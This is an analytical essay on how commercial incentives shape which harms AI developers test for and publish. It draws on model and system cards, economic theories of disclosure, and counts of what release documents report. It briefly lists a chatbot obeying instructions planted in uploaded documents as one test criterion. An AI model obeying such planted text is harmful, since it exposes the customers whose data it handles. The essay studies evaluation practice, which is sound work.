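# How commercial priorities shape which criteria count in AI safety evaluations

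## What a safety evaluation measures, and who has a say in it

An AI safety evaluation is a test, or more often a set of tests, of whether an AI system does or could do harm. Companies that build AI systems run these tests before release, and governments, outside laboratories and sometimes the companies that buy the systems run their own. Nobody can test for everything, so someone has to decide which harms to look for, how to measure them, what result is good enough and how much to make public. That person usually works for a business with a product to sell or a service to run. It is hard to tell from outside how far commercial priorities influence these decisions, because the published record looks the same whether nobody tested for a harm or a company tested for it and didn't disclose the results.

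### A bank's chatbot

Municipal Credit Union, a member-owned lender in New York City, plans to launch a chatbot. Pizzolato (2026), in *Why Municipal Credit Union is developing its own chatbot*, reports that more consumers now manage their money with the help of large language models, the text-generating systems behind products such as ChatGPT. The credit union also hopes the chatbot will eventually give it more insight into its members. These business reasons provide very little guidance on what to test.

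Suppose a bank buys a language model from an AI company, connects it to account records and help pages, and puts the result on its website as a customer-service chatbot. Here are ten things someone might want to know about it.

| What the chatbot might do | One way to measure it | Who has most reason to want the test |
|---|---|---|
| Leak account data | Share of attempts that extract another customer's details | The bank, its customers, its regulator |
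| Obey instructions hidden in an uploaded document | Share of planted instructions it carries out | The bank's security staff, the AI company |
| Give false advice about fees or loans | Share of answers that contradict the bank's own terms | The bank, its customers |
| Help a fraudster | Share of harmful requests it answers | The bank, its regulator, victims of fraud |
| Produce offensive text | Share of replies that a reviewer flags | The bank's marketing staff, the AI company |
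| Refuse ordinary questions | Share of harmless requests it declines | Product and sales staff, customers |
| Serve speakers of some dialects worse | Gap in correct answers between groups | The customers concerned, equality regulators |
| Foster dependence | No agreed measure | Customers, their families, consumer groups |
| Use a lot of energy | Electricity per conversation | Climate campaigners, people living near data centres |
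| Rest on badly treated data workers | Pay, hours, exposure to disturbing material | The workers, their unions |

The commercial reason to test is clear in the upper rows. If the chatbot reads out a stranger's balance, the bank pays fines and loses customers, so it has a reason to test even if nobody there cares about privacy for its own sake. The reason is weaker in the dialect row, because a customer who gets worse answers because of how she writes may give up and phone the branch, and then no complaint reaches anyone who could order a test. Dependence is even harder to notice, since a customer who consults the chatbot about every purchase looks like a satisfied one in the usage figures. Energy use and the treatment of data workers mostly harm outsiders, who neither run the system nor pay to use it and have no contract with anyone in the sale.

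A pilot in Singapore gives a little evidence about which of these rows organisations choose for themselves. In 2025, the AI Verify Foundation, a non-profit arm of the government's Infocomm Media Development Authority (IMDA), matched 17 organisations deploying generative AI applications with 16 specialist testing firms. The foundation's *Testing Real World GenAI Systems* describes deciding what to test as "a non-trivial exercise" and reports that most participants cared about accuracy and robustness, compliance with the rules for their particular use, and content safety. These criteria are all in the upper part of the table. But 17 volunteers is a small sample, and 12 of the 17 applications served internal users, for whom some of the rows hardly matter. The foundation also limited the pilot to technical testing of the applications, so participants could not have chosen to assess the conditions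 of data workers.

### The terms

A criterion is a property that a system is judged on, such as its willingness to help a fraudster. A metric is a number used to measure the criterion, such as the share of harmful requests the system answers. A threshold is the value of the metric at which a company blocks a release or has to add a safeguard.

People can agree on a criterion and still disagree about how to measure it. A plain count of harmful answers counts a vague remark about tax evasion the same as a working method for it. *Risk-Adjusted Harm Scoring for Automated Red Teaming for LLMs in Financial Services* (Dimino, Sarmah and Pasquali, 2026) therefore proposes a score that rises with the practical seriousness of what the model reveals. Thresholds also depend on the use, so a hospital will tolerate far fewer invented facts than a staff helpdesk will.

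The developer is the company or group that builds the model, and the deployer is the organisation that puts it to use. A first-party evaluation is one that the developer runs or reports itself. A third-party evaluation is one that an outside body runs, even if the developer pays for it. The Singapore organisers had a stricter requirement, that the tester had neither built nor deployed the application. A bank testing a chatbot it had deployed would not qualify, even if another company had built the model.

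### Model cards and system cards

Much of what the public knows about these tests comes from documents that developers write about their own products. *Model Cards for Model Reporting* (Mitchell, Wu and colleagues, 2018), written mostly by people at Google, introduced the form. Commercial face-analysis systems were already in use when researchers found that they made many more errors on darker-skinned women. Makers of machine-learning models did not routinely publish how their products performed under different conditions, as makers of electronic components do in datasheets. The paper proposed a record of one or two pages for each released model, giving its intended uses, metrics, test data, ethical considerations, and results broken down by group (age, sex, skin type) and by combinations of groups.

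Mitchell and colleagues recognized that the choice of metric favors some people's interests over others'. In a surveillance system, for example, the operators want few missed detections, while the people being watched want few false alarms. They proposed that developers report all the error rates and explain which ones they prioritized. They also accommodated commercial interests by allowing model cards to omit proprietary training techniques, and they conceded that a card's accuracy depends on the integrity of whoever writes it.

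The model card template by Mitchell and colleagues includes "decision thresholds", which are cut-offs inside a classifier, such as the score above which a smile detector reports a smile. It has no line for the result that would have stopped the release. Mitchell and colleagues pictured the card accompanying a model after a careful review had already found that the benefits outweigh the risks.

A model card describes a single model, so it fits badly when a product contains several. In February 2022, Procope, Cheema and colleagues, all at Meta, proposed the system card in *System-Level Transparency of Machine Learning*. A system card shows how a product's models, human reviewers and ordinary software fit together, and walks the reader through an example. Meta chose Instagram's feed ranking for the pilot (Meta, 2022). The card was meant to explain how the product worked, and Procope and colleagues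 left fairness, robustness and accountability for later versions.

OpenAI used the format differently, mainly to describe risks. Its system card for GPT-4, an appendix to the *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023), credits both earlier kinds of card and covers usage policies, access controls and monitoring as well as the model. Most of it deals with twelve areas of risk, from hallucination (fluent but false statements) to weapons, which OpenAI examined with the help of more than 50 outside experts. According to *Blueprints of Trust* (Sidhpurwala, Fox and colleagues, 2025), OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta were all publishing system cards by 2025, while Microsoft issued "transparency notes" and Google mostly kept to model cards. No common standard governs the contents, so each developer decides what to include.

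### Four places where a criterion can drop out

Getting from a possible harm to a published result takes four decisions, and a criterion can be dropped at any of them. Different staff favor different outcomes at each one. The descriptions of staff below are expectations based on their jobs. Individuals differ, and safety researchers also have careers and shares in the company.

**A criterion can be left out because nobody chooses it.** IMDA publishes a voluntary guide for companies that test applications like the bank's chatbot. The 2025 draft, summarised in AI Verify Foundation's *What’s next?*, covered hallucination, undesirable content, data disclosure and adversarial attack. Nothing on that list would have prompted a bank to compare dialects. The final version adds a fifth risk, bias in decision-making, according to AI Verify Foundation's *Resource Library*. Neither version covers dependence,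 energy use or data work. IMDA says in its *Starter Kit for Testing LLM-Based Applications for Safety and Reliability* (2026) that it drew on testing at over 30 companies and on comments from more than 60. Such a process would probably bring up companies' own worries, but company input did not simply shorten the list, since bias was added after the consultation.

OpenAI said it chose areas for expert testing of GPT-4 partly because earlier systems had shown risks there and partly because users were taking an interest in them. It also acknowledged that its way of finding experts probably favoured risks already "top of mind" among academics and AI firms. Even so, the twelve areas included overreliance and economic impacts, which paying customers were not obviously asking it to test.

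Product staff want tests for whatever users complain about, and sales staff want tests for whatever customers put in their questionnaires. Lawyers want tests for harms listed in statutes. Policy staff, who deal with governments, add harms that legislators have raised in public. Safety staff usually want the longest list, including rare and severe harms.

An evaluation can name a criterion without measuring it. One of the two sample cards in Mitchell and colleagues' paper is for a smile detector. It lists race, skin type, camera and lighting among the factors likely to affect accuracy, but reports results only for age and gender because the public dataset had no labels for the other factors. The template asks the writer to explain any such gap, which helps readers distinguish a criterion nobody thought of from one that somebody thought of but could not or did not test.

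In April 2026 the Alan Turing Institute, a British research body, held a workshop with the UK's financial regulator and more than 30 senior people from banks, insurers and public bodies. Goel's *Evaluating Emerging AI Systems in Financial Services* records a panel's warning that if testing is slow, business teams may bypass the bank's model-risk department. Product staff will therefore prefer a quick automatic test, while safety staff will prefer a slower one in which people try to break the system. Salespeople want a number that rivals also publish, and policy staff want one that regulators recognise. A lawyer may wonder whether to create a written result at all, because a court could later demand it.

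OpenAI's *DALL·E 3 System Card* (2023) reports how the company measured a bias in its product, but gives no minimum score that the product had to reach. DALL·E 3 turns text into pictures, and by default it drew people who were disproportionately white, female and young. OpenAI tried several ways of rewriting users' requests to get more varied pictures and scored each against its own idea of good behaviour. The best setting scored 77.1, but OpenAI launched with one that scored 64.0, citing latency (the delay before an answer), performance and user experience. The scores are only meaningful relative to one another, so a reader cannot tell how bad 64.0 is. To its credit, OpenAI disclosed the trade-off itself.

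Bankers at the Turing workshop, who deploy these systems, had the same trouble. Goel reports complaints that there were too many metrics and dashboards, that it was unclear what counts as acceptable, and that it was uncertain who should decide when the issues range from bias to security to harassment. Safety staff generally want a limit fixed before the results come in. Product staff want room to accept a slightly lower score in exchange for a faster service, and sales staff have promised a launch date. Lawyers can accept a limit set by a regulator but are warier of one the company sets itself, because missing it looks like a broken promise. Policy staff, who may have to announce the limit, want one the company can meet.

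**The company measures something but does not publish the result.** Suppose the developer of the bank's model tests it in six dialects, finds a wide gap between them, and publishes only the average. This is selective reporting, and readers can seldom detect it from published documents alone. Sales staff want to publish the flattering figures, while lawyers want to publish fewer figures overall. Policy staff need enough disclosure to show good faith, but product staff worry about revealing design secrets. Safety staff are often torn because the results could help other researchers but sometimes also attackers.

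### Why a criterion might be missing

Commercial interest is one of five recurring explanations for a missing criterion, so the omission alone does not prove wrongdoing. The five explanations predict different things.

Developers may leave a criterion out because no valid test for it exists. Participants in the Turing workshop's poll said they still lacked benchmarks for whether a system follows policy, stays within its limits and hands over to a human when it should. If the lack of a test is the reason, developers with quite different business models should all leave the criterion out, and they should start reporting it soon after a good test appears. A usable public test that predates the release is strong evidence against this explanation. But tests exist because somebody paid for them. If no customer asks about dependence, nobody may fund the work of measuring it, in which case the lack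 of a test itself has a commercial cause.

A developer might withhold a result because publishing it could be dangerous. Procope and colleagues worried that a detailed card could help an attacker reverse-engineer the system, and suggested giving different readers different amounts of detail. The developer can still disclose that it ran the test, and can show the result in confidence to a government body or an auditor. The danger is a good reason to withhold the exact wording that makes a chatbot leak account data, but hardly a reason to withhold electricity consumption.

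Some risks are small enough to justify less testing. OpenAI did not focus its expert testing of DALL·E 3 on self-replication, reasoning that an image generator does not meaningfully change that risk, and few people would object. Such reasoning is more convincing when the developer writes it down before release, people with no stake in the product agree with it, and later incidents do not contradict it. A developer that relies on it also commits to testing if a new version makes the risk larger.

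A developer may also reasonably leave some criteria to the bank using its model, because the bank knows its customers and its rules and the developer does not. Dimino and colleagues argue that general-purpose tests miss failures peculiar to finance, where a harmful request can be worded like a legitimate professional one. But someone needs to check whether banks do test for these criteria, and whether they can. Participants at the Turing workshop described limited information about outside suppliers' models and limited leverage over the suppliers. Sometimes a bank can only enter questions and look at the answers. If the bank lacks the access to test a criterion the developer has left to it, that criterion goes untested.

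Last, the company may have two separate motives for an omission, since it may gain by not knowing or by not saying. A company that never runs a test has no bad result for a court to find, while one that runs it and hides the answer takes a different risk. The best evidence is an internal memo in which someone proposes a test and someone else rejects it over cost, delay or sales. One would also expect omissions to cluster where outsiders bear the harm, even when that harm is easy to measure, and a company to report a test in the years it does well on it and drop it in the years it does badly. Sudden disclosure when a large customer or a new law demands it also suggests one of these motives.

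*Current Model Cards Are Insufficient for Downstream Governance of Open-Weight Foundation Models* (Chae, Kim and colleagues, 2026) examined the 500 most-downloaded models on Hugging Face, a site where developers share models that anyone can run. A model's popularity explained less than 1% of the variation in how much its model card covered safety and governance, and the identity of its developer mattered much more. This casts doubt on the idea that popular models get fuller safety documentation because more customers ask for it. However, the study measured coverage by counting keywords, which is a crude method, and it looked at free downloads rather than sales, so customer pressure may still affect the documentation of products that companies pay for. A developer's usual way of writing documentation may also have commercial origins.

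Several explanations can hold at once, and evidence tends to rule out only some of them. Suppose the developer of the bank's model publishes nothing about dialects, even though good dialect tests were available a year before release, the results would not help an attacker, and banks had told the developer that they could not run the tests themselves. Then the developer either thought the gap was small or preferred not to look. Distinguishing between these two explanations will probably require a document or a witness from inside the company.

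## Theory: why a company would test for some harms and not others

A company can fail to look for a harm without anyone there deciding to hide it. Economists have described two ways this can happen. In one, staff put their effort into whatever their employer measures and rewards. In the other, sellers keep quiet about poor results because buyers cannot tell whether a test went badly or was never run. Sociologists of law described a third, in which companies respond to a vague law with a procedure that suits them, and that procedure comes to define what the law means in practice. These theories grew out of debates about schoolteachers, product sellers and job discrimination, so their assumptions may not hold for an AI developer.

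### Effort follows the reward

Around 1990, Americans were arguing about whether to pay teachers according to their pupils' test scores. Opponents feared that teachers would drill the basic skills on the test and neglect curiosity and clear writing. *Multitask Principal-Agent Analyses* (Holmstrom and Milgrom, 1991) showed that the opponents could be right even if the tests were accurate and teachers responded strongly to money.

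Their argument is easiest to follow with a building contractor. A homeowner wants the contractor to work carefully, which nobody can measure, and to finish on time, which anyone can. Call the attention spent on care t₁ and the attention spent on punctuality t₂. The homeowner pays a fixed fee plus a bonus a for each unit of measured punctuality m. The contractor then chooses t₁ and t₂ to maximize

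a × m(t₂) − C(t₁ + t₂),

where C is the personal cost of the total effort. Care appears only in the cost, so any positive bonus drives t₁ to zero. If a careless job is worthless, the homeowner does best to offer no bonus and pay a flat fee. The flat fee works because Holmstrom and Milgrom assume that people are content to work up to a point without extra pay, and within that limit don't mind how they divide their time.

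A developer's safety staff would be in the contractor's position if managers judged them by how well the chatbot resists planted instructions and how quickly they clear each release. An hour spent checking whether the chatbot works less well for dialect speakers would improve neither measure, so the dialect test would never become a priority, even if nobody forbade it.

This result depends on the tasks competing for the same attention. Holmstrom and Milgrom find that rewarding the measured task becomes more attractive when doing it makes the unmeasured one easier. A team that writes software to attack a chatbot with thousands of planted instructions can probably reuse much of it to look for leaked account data. It can reuse much less to study dependence on the chatbot, which may require following real users for months.

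A flat fee does little to help in a market, since customers pay for the product they prefer. Within a company, however, Holmstrom and Milgrom conclude that an employer should give easily measured tasks to one worker and hard-to-measure tasks to another, with strong incentives only for the first. A developer could similarly assign tests for dependence and dialects to a separate team whose pay and promotion are unaffected by launch dates.

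*The Benchmark Ceiling* (Esposito and Zhang, 2026) models who would pay to develop tests for things that are hard to measure. It assumes that a private company that makes a benchmark, a standard test used to compare AI models, captures only a fraction of the value that a valid test has for society. The company therefore stops investing too early. This result follows almost immediately from the assumption, so the useful question is how small the fraction is for each harm. A firm selling security tests to banks can recover a good part of the value, but it is hard to think who would buy a test of how a chatbot affects its users' families.

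### What buyers make of silence

A seller offers closed boxes that could hold anywhere from 0 to 100 apples. The seller knows the number and cannot lie about it, but may say nothing or be vague. Grossman (1981), in *The Informational Role of Warranties and Private Disclosure about Product Quality*, argued that a sensible buyer will treat an unlabelled box as empty. If it held three apples, the seller could have said "at least three" and charged more. By the same reasoning, the buyer will take "at least six" to mean exactly six. The seller expects this and labels the box with the actual number. Milgrom (1981), in *Good News and Bad News*, proved a similar result for a salesman who holds several pieces of data about a product.

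Suppose four AI developers have tested their models for a gap in accuracy between dialects, and the gaps are 2, 6, 14 and 18 percentage points. Buyers know that all four ran the test and what the four results were, but not which developer got which. If no one publishes, buyers expect the average gap, 10, from each developer, so the developers with gaps of 2 and 6 gain by publishing. Buyers then expect 16 from the remaining two, so the developer with 14 publishes as well. Buyers can now work out by elimination that the last developer's gap is 18. Economists call this unravelling, and if it worked in practice, there would be little need for laws that force companies to disclose.

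The argument that sellers will disclose everything requires buyers to know that the seller has the information. *Disclosure of Nonproprietary Information* (Dye, 1985) set out to explain why managers are reluctant to release information that would move their company's share price without affecting its business. Its answer is that a manager may have nothing to release, and outsiders cannot tell when this is the case. Smith's *Disclosure and Financial Markets Lecture 8* lists this explanation under "probabilistic information endowment".

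The unravelling stops halfway if the example includes four more developers who never ran the dialect test and whose models happen to have the same four gaps as the first four. If the tested developers with gaps of 14 and 18 say nothing, buyers face six silent developers with an average gap of (4 × 10 + 14 + 18) / 6 = 12. Both tested developers are better off if buyers assume their gap is 12 than if they publish the real figure, so they stay silent.

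In Dye's model, chance determines whether the manager has any information. An AI developer can choose whether to run a test, and one that expects a poor result can skip it and truthfully say it has no figures. A system card that listed every test the developer ran, including those with withheld results, would restore some of the pressure to publish results, but it would do nothing about tests the developer never ran.

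The result is also weaker when documents are long. Milgrom considered a buyer who can take in only k facts out of a larger number, and found an equilibrium in which the salesman always reports the k most favorable ones. The buyer expects this and assumes that everything left out is no better than the least favorable fact reported. But a bank that reads five of a developer's forty results can only be suspicious of the other 35 in general, and will not learn which of them are alarming.

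The unravelling doesn't start when the harm falls on outsiders. Each step in Grossman's argument depends on a seller being able to charge more by revealing something good about its product. A bank may not pay more for a model whose data workers had decent wages, so even the developer with the best record has no sales reason to publish it. Buyers then have no reason to think worse of developers that don't publish theirs.

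### When a procedure replaces the aim

Legislators can require tests that the market does not reward, but usually only in general terms. Lauren Edelman, a sociologist of law, studied how American employers responded to civil-rights laws that banned discrimination without specifying what employers had to do. Many set up equal-opportunity offices, written policies and internal complaint procedures. Judges came to accept the existence of these procedures as evidence that an employer had obeyed the law, sometimes without asking whether they reduced discrimination. This is symbolic compliance, and it can happen without cynicism. Personnel staff and lawyers had to turn a vague duty into specific tasks, and they chose tasks that were easy for an office to carry out.

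Algorithmic impact assessments seem open to the same process. In these assessments, a company examines the likely social effects of a system and records what it found and decided. Selbst (2021), in *An Institutional View Of Algorithmic Impact Assessments*, argues that only the people who built a system have the expertise and information to assess it, so a regulator must leave the technology firm a lot of discretion and needs its willing cooperation. Selbst still sees value in the assessments, because a record of what developers decided and why can help to hold them to account and help policymakers write better rules later. Metcalf, Moss and colleagues (2021), in *Algorithmic Impact Assessments and Accountability*, worry that "impact" could come to mean whatever organizations find convenient to measure, which may differ from the harms people suffer.

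Suppose a law tells chatbot companies to "assess risks to users' emotional wellbeing". One company pays 200 testers to chat with its product for ten minutes and fill in a mood questionnaire. The test is cheap and repeatable, but ten minutes is too short for almost anyone to become dependent on a chatbot. Other companies copy the test, a standards committee they all sit on writes it into a standard, and the regulator accepts it because there is no rival method. Every company now reports on emotional wellbeing, so a count of companies that mention it would show great progress, even though the test can rarely detect dependence.

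### What a test is worth to the company

An example with invented numbers shows how a developer might decide whether to run a test. The developer sells a chatbot and is considering two tests. Each costs 1 and has a 0.3 chance of finding a fault, which the developer must then fix. The value of a test is therefore 0.3 times the net gain from a fix, minus 1.

| | Hidden-instruction attacks | Emotional dependence |
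|---|---|---|
| Sales gained from the fix | 10 | 1 |
| Usage revenue lost through the fix | 0 | 3 |
| Cost of leaving a legal record | 0 | 2 |
| Net gain from the fix | 10 | −4 |
| Value of the test to the company | 0.3 × 10 − 1 = +2 | 0.3 × (−4) − 1 = −2.2 |

The company runs the test for hidden instructions and skips the one for dependence. Suppose fixing the dependence fault would be worth 20 to society, including the company. Then the test is worth 0.3 × 20 − 1 = 5 to society, but the company still skips it.

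The price of the test matters little here, because its value to the company would still be 0.3 × (−4) = −1.2 if a charity ran the dependence test for free. Normally you can ignore information, so the most you can lose by getting it is what you paid for it. The company cannot ignore what it finds, since it has to make the fix and live with the record, so it would pay to avoid finding out. Removing only the legal cost would also leave the test's value negative, at 0.3 × (1 − 3) − 1 = −1.6.

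With a penalty of 3 for not testing, the company now tests, because it loses 2.2 on average by testing and 3 by not testing. But suppose the ten-minute questionnaire costs 0.2, never finds a fault and satisfies the regulator. The company will then prefer the questionnaire to both the real test and no test. A rule that penalizes companies for not testing therefore also has to specify how good the test must be.

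The numbers also depend on how the company earns money. The loss of 3 in usage makes sense for a chatbot that carries advertising or charges by the message. But a company that charges a flat monthly fee pays for the computing behind every conversation, so it might save money if its heaviest users talked to the chatbot less.

### Recent models of strategic evaluation

Economists and computer scientists have begun to model AI testing. *Strategic Evaluation* (Truong, Wang and colleagues, 2026) describes an evaluator who wants models to do well on everything that matters to society, and a developer who wants only a high score. Each knows some of the relevant tasks, and there may be others that neither has thought of. The evaluator announces how it will score models, the developer builds one, and the evaluator scores it.

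If the evaluator publishes a fixed list of tasks, the developer has no incentive to work on anything else. This is the same as the teacher problem, except that the reward is a leaderboard position instead of pay. Truong and colleagues prove that whenever the list is incomplete, society will in some circumstances get a worse model than it could have had.

Their remedy is to keep the tasks private and draw one at random, so that the developer prepares for everything it thinks might come up. The shortfall for society is then at most 4 × B × D, where B is the largest difference in score that any task can show between two models, and D is the distance, on a scale from 0 to 1, between the developer's guess about the test and society's actual priorities. Since the shortfall can never exceed B anyway, this bound is only informative when D is below a quarter, meaning the developer guesses rather well.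 A random draw gives a developer no reason to work on emotional dependence if it is sure that nobody will test for it.

A score based on one task is also very noisy. Drawing more tasks each round steadies the score but lets the developer learn what the evaluator tends to ask, so secrecy helps less over many rounds. Truong and colleagues simulated this with data from 48 AI systems on MMLU-Pro, a broad exam of knowledge and reasoning. They identified eight underlying skills in the data and let the evaluator know only the tasks that used four of them, 90 out of 400. Over 200 rounds, the mismatch kept growing if the evaluator never widened its tests, and grew faster when it revealed more tasks per round. If the evaluator kept finding and filling gaps, the mismatch rose for a while and then fell. The worst combination was to publish everything and update rarely, which is what many benchmarks do.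 HELM, a well-known collection of tests from Stanford, added only about 20 new benchmarks in five years. Truong and colleagues acknowledge that private tests are harder for the public to check.

*The AI Evaluation Ecosystem* (Dave, Truong and colleagues, 2026) uses a computer simulation with many more actors. Six AI companies divide their budgets each month between research, safety and product work. The other actors are an evaluator, a regulator, news media, four kinds of funder and 51 groups of customers. Language models make the decisions for the companies, funders and regulator in some runs, and simple rules do in others. Dave and colleagues set the simulated benchmarks to weight reasoning and coding more than customers' needs justified, and to weight safety too little late in a run. They measured the gap between a company's benchmark score and how satisfied the matching customers were.

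In the runs with language models, replacing public benchmarks with private ones shrank this gap on 10 of 13 benchmarks and widened it on three, including clinical reasoning. The public version of that benchmark mostly rewarded medical knowledge. The private version gave more credit for general reasoning, which the companies were already good at, so scores rose but customers were no better served.

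This is a useful warning against treating secrecy as a cure, but it offers little evidence about whether companies change what they work on. In the rule-based runs, more than 90% of the shift came from scoring the same models with different weights, and on 11 of the 13 benchmarks the models' real abilities did not detectably change. Dave and colleagues chose the weights themselves, left out companies' internal testing, and state that the simulation "predicts no real market". Truong and colleagues assume a well-meaning outside evaluator whom the developer cannot refuse. Neither model therefore covers how a developer decides which harms to test for in-house and which results to publish. The older theories are still the better guide to those decisions.

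### Reasons to expect broad testing

A company that hopes to sell for years can lose more than one sale if its product is bad. The usual source for this argument is Klein and Leffler (1981), *The Role of Market Forces in Assuring Contractual Performance*. *Product Quality with Information Dissemination and Switching Costs* (Rasmusen 1989) summarizes it: sellers keep quality high when they expect future prices to exceed the cost of production, because cheating would put those profits at risk. Suppose a bank's business brings a developer a profit of 1 a year, worth about 10 today at an interest rate of 10%. If the bank is sure to find out that the developer skipped a test and leave, skipping it saves 4 but loses 10. If there is only a 0.3 chance that the bank finds out, the expected loss is 3, so the developer gains by skipping the test. Reputation therefore gives developers a strong reason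 to test for stolen account data and wrong advice about fees, which customers notice and can trace to the chatbot. It gives them little reason to test for dependence, which develops slowly and has many possible causes. Reputation also works only when there is a profit margin worth protecting, and price competition can remove that margin.

Liability can also give a company a reason to test for harm to people who never bought anything, because a court can make it pay for that harm. In the worked example, the dependence test becomes worthwhile for the company once a fix saves it a little over 7.3 in expected damages, far less than the 20 that society gains. With a saving of 8, the test is worth 0.3 × (8 − 4) − 1 = +0.2. This assumes that the company would owe the same damages if it had not tested. If courts are harsher on companies that knew about a fault, liability also raises the cost of the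 legal record and may discourage testing. Only evidence from real cases can show which effect is stronger.

Grossman describes another way the market can reward quality that buyers cannot check. A car buyer can't verify how well a factory built the car, but can see whether it breaks down, so the maker can offer a warranty against breakdowns. If the warranty offers less than full cover, buyers will suspect the car is of lower quality. An AI developer could likewise promise to repay a bank for losses from leaked data, and would then want to test for leaks thoroughly. But this promise would protect the bank, not a data worker.

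A large developer also has reason to test well beyond what customers ask for. It sells many products under one name, and customers who cannot judge most criteria themselves may take a single scandal as a sign of general carelessness. The developer cannot predict which harm will cause that scandal. This would help explain why OpenAI had outside experts examine GPT-4 for overreliance and economic impacts, although staff concern about these harms would explain it too.

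### Predictions

Energy use is a good test of whether the harms developers leave out are mostly those that outsiders bear, because electricity is easy to meter. If developers publish energy figures as regularly as results on resistance to misuse, without being legally required to, the commercial explanation is wrong or at least much too simple.

If Grossman and Milgrom are right about buyers, few developers should withhold their results once everyone knows that every developer has run a given test, and the best performers should publish first. If developers are known to have a result but withhold it and lose no customers, that would be evidence that buyers do not infer that the result is bad, as the theory predicts, or do not care about the harm.

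Companies should adopt free tests quickly when fixing the harm they measure would help sales, and slowly when it would hurt them. A good free test for user dependence, if one appeared, would be an especially useful check on this, because companies that charge a flat fee should adopt it sooner than those that earn more from longer use. If both adopted it equally quickly, that would suggest that the lack of a test had been the obstacle.

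If compliance is symbolic, a legal duty to test will quickly raise the number of companies reporting a test but barely affect how many faults they find or products they change. If faults and fixes rise along with the reports, the duty is working as legislators intended. If the reputation argument is right, developers who depend on long contracts will test more widely than those selling to one-time buyers, including for harms that no customer has mentioned. If their extra tests cover only what their customers ask about, repeat business makes testing more thorough but not broader.

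## What model cards and system cards report and leave out

If sales and legal worries decide what developers look into, their release documents should give more detail on harms that customers notice than on harms to outsiders. Several research teams have counted what these documents contain, and recent releases mostly fit this expectation. Older ones fit it less well, because in 2022 developers reported their energy use in more detail than their models' tendency to produce offensive text.

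### Seven subjects in 186 releases

*Who Evaluates AI's Social Impacts?* (Reuel, Ghosh et al., 2025) examines what developers published when they released 186 general-purpose models between 2018 and the third quarter of 2025. It also covers 248 later sources, such as research papers and public leaderboards, most of them by outsiders.

Annotators scored each release from 0 to 3 on seven subjects. On bias, for example, a developer that publishes nothing gets a 0. Writing "we check our model for bias" earns a 1, and reporting a percentage on a named bias test earns a 2. To get a 3, the developer must also explain the data, the method and the limits well enough for a reader to make sense of the result. The scale is more lenient for energy and money, where a developer gets a 1 just for naming its chips and how long they ran, since a reader could estimate both from that. When two annotators scored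 the same item, they gave it the same score 85% of the time.

The detail column below leaves out zeros. It is calculated from the paper's quarterly averages and its count of releases that mention each subject. A third-party entry is an outside result for one model on one subject.

| Subject | Releases that mention it | Average detail where mentioned | Third-party entries |
|---|---|---|---|
| Offensive or culturally sensitive content | 50% | 1.8 | 1,388 |
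| Financial cost of the model | 46% | 1.2 | 164 |
| Energy and emissions | 41% | 1.6 | 154 |
| Worse performance for some groups | 35% | 2.0 | 386 |
| Bias and stereotypes | 33% | 2.1 | 465 |
| Privacy | 17% | 1.6 | 162 |
| Data and moderation labor | 8% | 1.5 | 0 |

Releases mention offensive content most often, which is unsurprising because it embarrasses the company in public. They mention labor harms, which fall on outsiders, least often. But energy use also harms outsiders, and more releases mention it than mention bias. This is partly because the lenient scoring counts naming the chips as mentioning energy use, and many developers name their chips for technical readers who have no interest in emissions.

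Reuel and colleagues report an average score of 0.77 for developers' own reports and 2.64 for third-party ones. The comparison favors third parties, because a developer gets a 0 for every subject it leaves out of a release, whereas the dataset seems to include third-party entries only where somebody ran a test. The 0.77 also appears to include reports that developers published after release, because the release documents alone average about 0.56. Without the zeros, the release documents average about 1.7. Developers who mention a subject are still vaguer about it than third parties, but by about one point instead of nearly two.

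Reuel and colleagues also ran a regression that controlled for year, country and type of organization. Developers still scored lower on six of the seven subjects, but the regression used the same zeros, so it has the same problem.

Labor was the exception, because the search found no outside evaluations of it for comparison. Only 15 of the 186 releases (8.06%) mentioned the people who label data or screen disturbing material. Anyone can test a chatbot for slurs by typing questions into it, but this doesn't reveal what a data worker earned.

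### Energy reporting fell, and bias reporting partly recovered

The next table gives average scores for all releases in each period, including releases that scored zero. The yearly averages weight each quarter by its number of models.

| Period | Models | Energy and emissions | Bias and stereotypes | Offensive or sensitive content |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2022 | 17 | 1.71 | 0.94 | 1.12 |
| 2023 | 38 | 0.58 | 0.87 | 0.92 |
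| 2024 | 74 | 0.65 | 0.58 | 0.95 |
| 2025, first quarter | 14 | 0.21 | 0.57 | 0.79 |
| 2025, second quarter | 22 | 0.27 | 0.32 | 0.55 |
| 2025, third quarter | 11 | 0.18 | 1.09 | 1.36 |

Energy reporting averaged 2.25 in the third quarter of 2022, 0.75 two quarters later and 0.45 by the end of 2023. It recovered to 0.79 in late 2024 before falling to its lowest levels since early 2022. An average of 0.18 across 11 models amounts to two points in total, so at most two of the 11 releases contained anything about energy. Reuel and colleagues date the significant decline to after the third quarter of 2023, though most of the drop in the quarterly averages had occurred by then.

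They also describe bias reporting as declining, which was true until mid-2025, when the average rose to 1.09, its highest level since early 2023. This could be a real recovery, or it could reflect which models happened to come out that summer. With only 11 releases, four fully detailed bias reports would be enough to produce that average.

The same doubt applies to the fall in energy reporting. Universities averaged 1.50 on energy and non-profits 1.33, against 0.59 for companies. If companies made up more of the later releases, the average would have dropped even if no developer had changed its reporting. Following one developer over time is therefore more informative. Meta published detailed bias results for its OPT, LLaMA 1 and Llama 2 models but mentioned bias only vaguely in its most recent release, and Reuel and colleagues found similar declines at Google and Anthropic.

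*The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) scores AI companies on how much they disclose, including about energy use. In 2024, AI21 Labs, an Israeli company that sells language models to businesses, told the Index team that training its model had taken between 570,000 and 760,000 kilowatt-hours. Although it clearly knew how to make such an estimate, in 2025 it gave no figure for its newer model and pointed instead to its computing suppliers' sustainability programs.

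Energy use was supposed to be the test case for the commercial explanation, because it is easy to measure and mostly harms outsiders. In the first three quarters of 2025, developers scored 0.23 on energy and 0.81 on offensive content, which supports that explanation. The 2022 figures do not support it, because developers reported energy use in some detail that year. Who bears the harm cannot by itself explain the change, so either developers' incentives changed or different kinds of developer were publishing.

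### Rankings depend on the subjects

Google had the highest average among the largest developers in the count by Reuel and colleagues, at 1.30 over 15 releases. Meta followed with 1.18 over eight, then OpenAI with 0.74 over 17 and Anthropic with 0.51 over nine. The French company Mistral averaged 0.32, and xAI scored zero on every subject for all three of its releases. American developers averaged 0.72 and Chinese developers 0.31.

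The totals don't show the large differences between subjects. Meta averaged 2.75 on energy, close to full marks, while Anthropic scored zero. Anthropic did not outscore Meta on any subject in the table. However, the seven subjects Reuel and colleagues scored did not include tests for severe risks such as biological weapons, or joint evaluations of those risks with outside laboratories, so the scores don't establish that Anthropic publishes less about safety.

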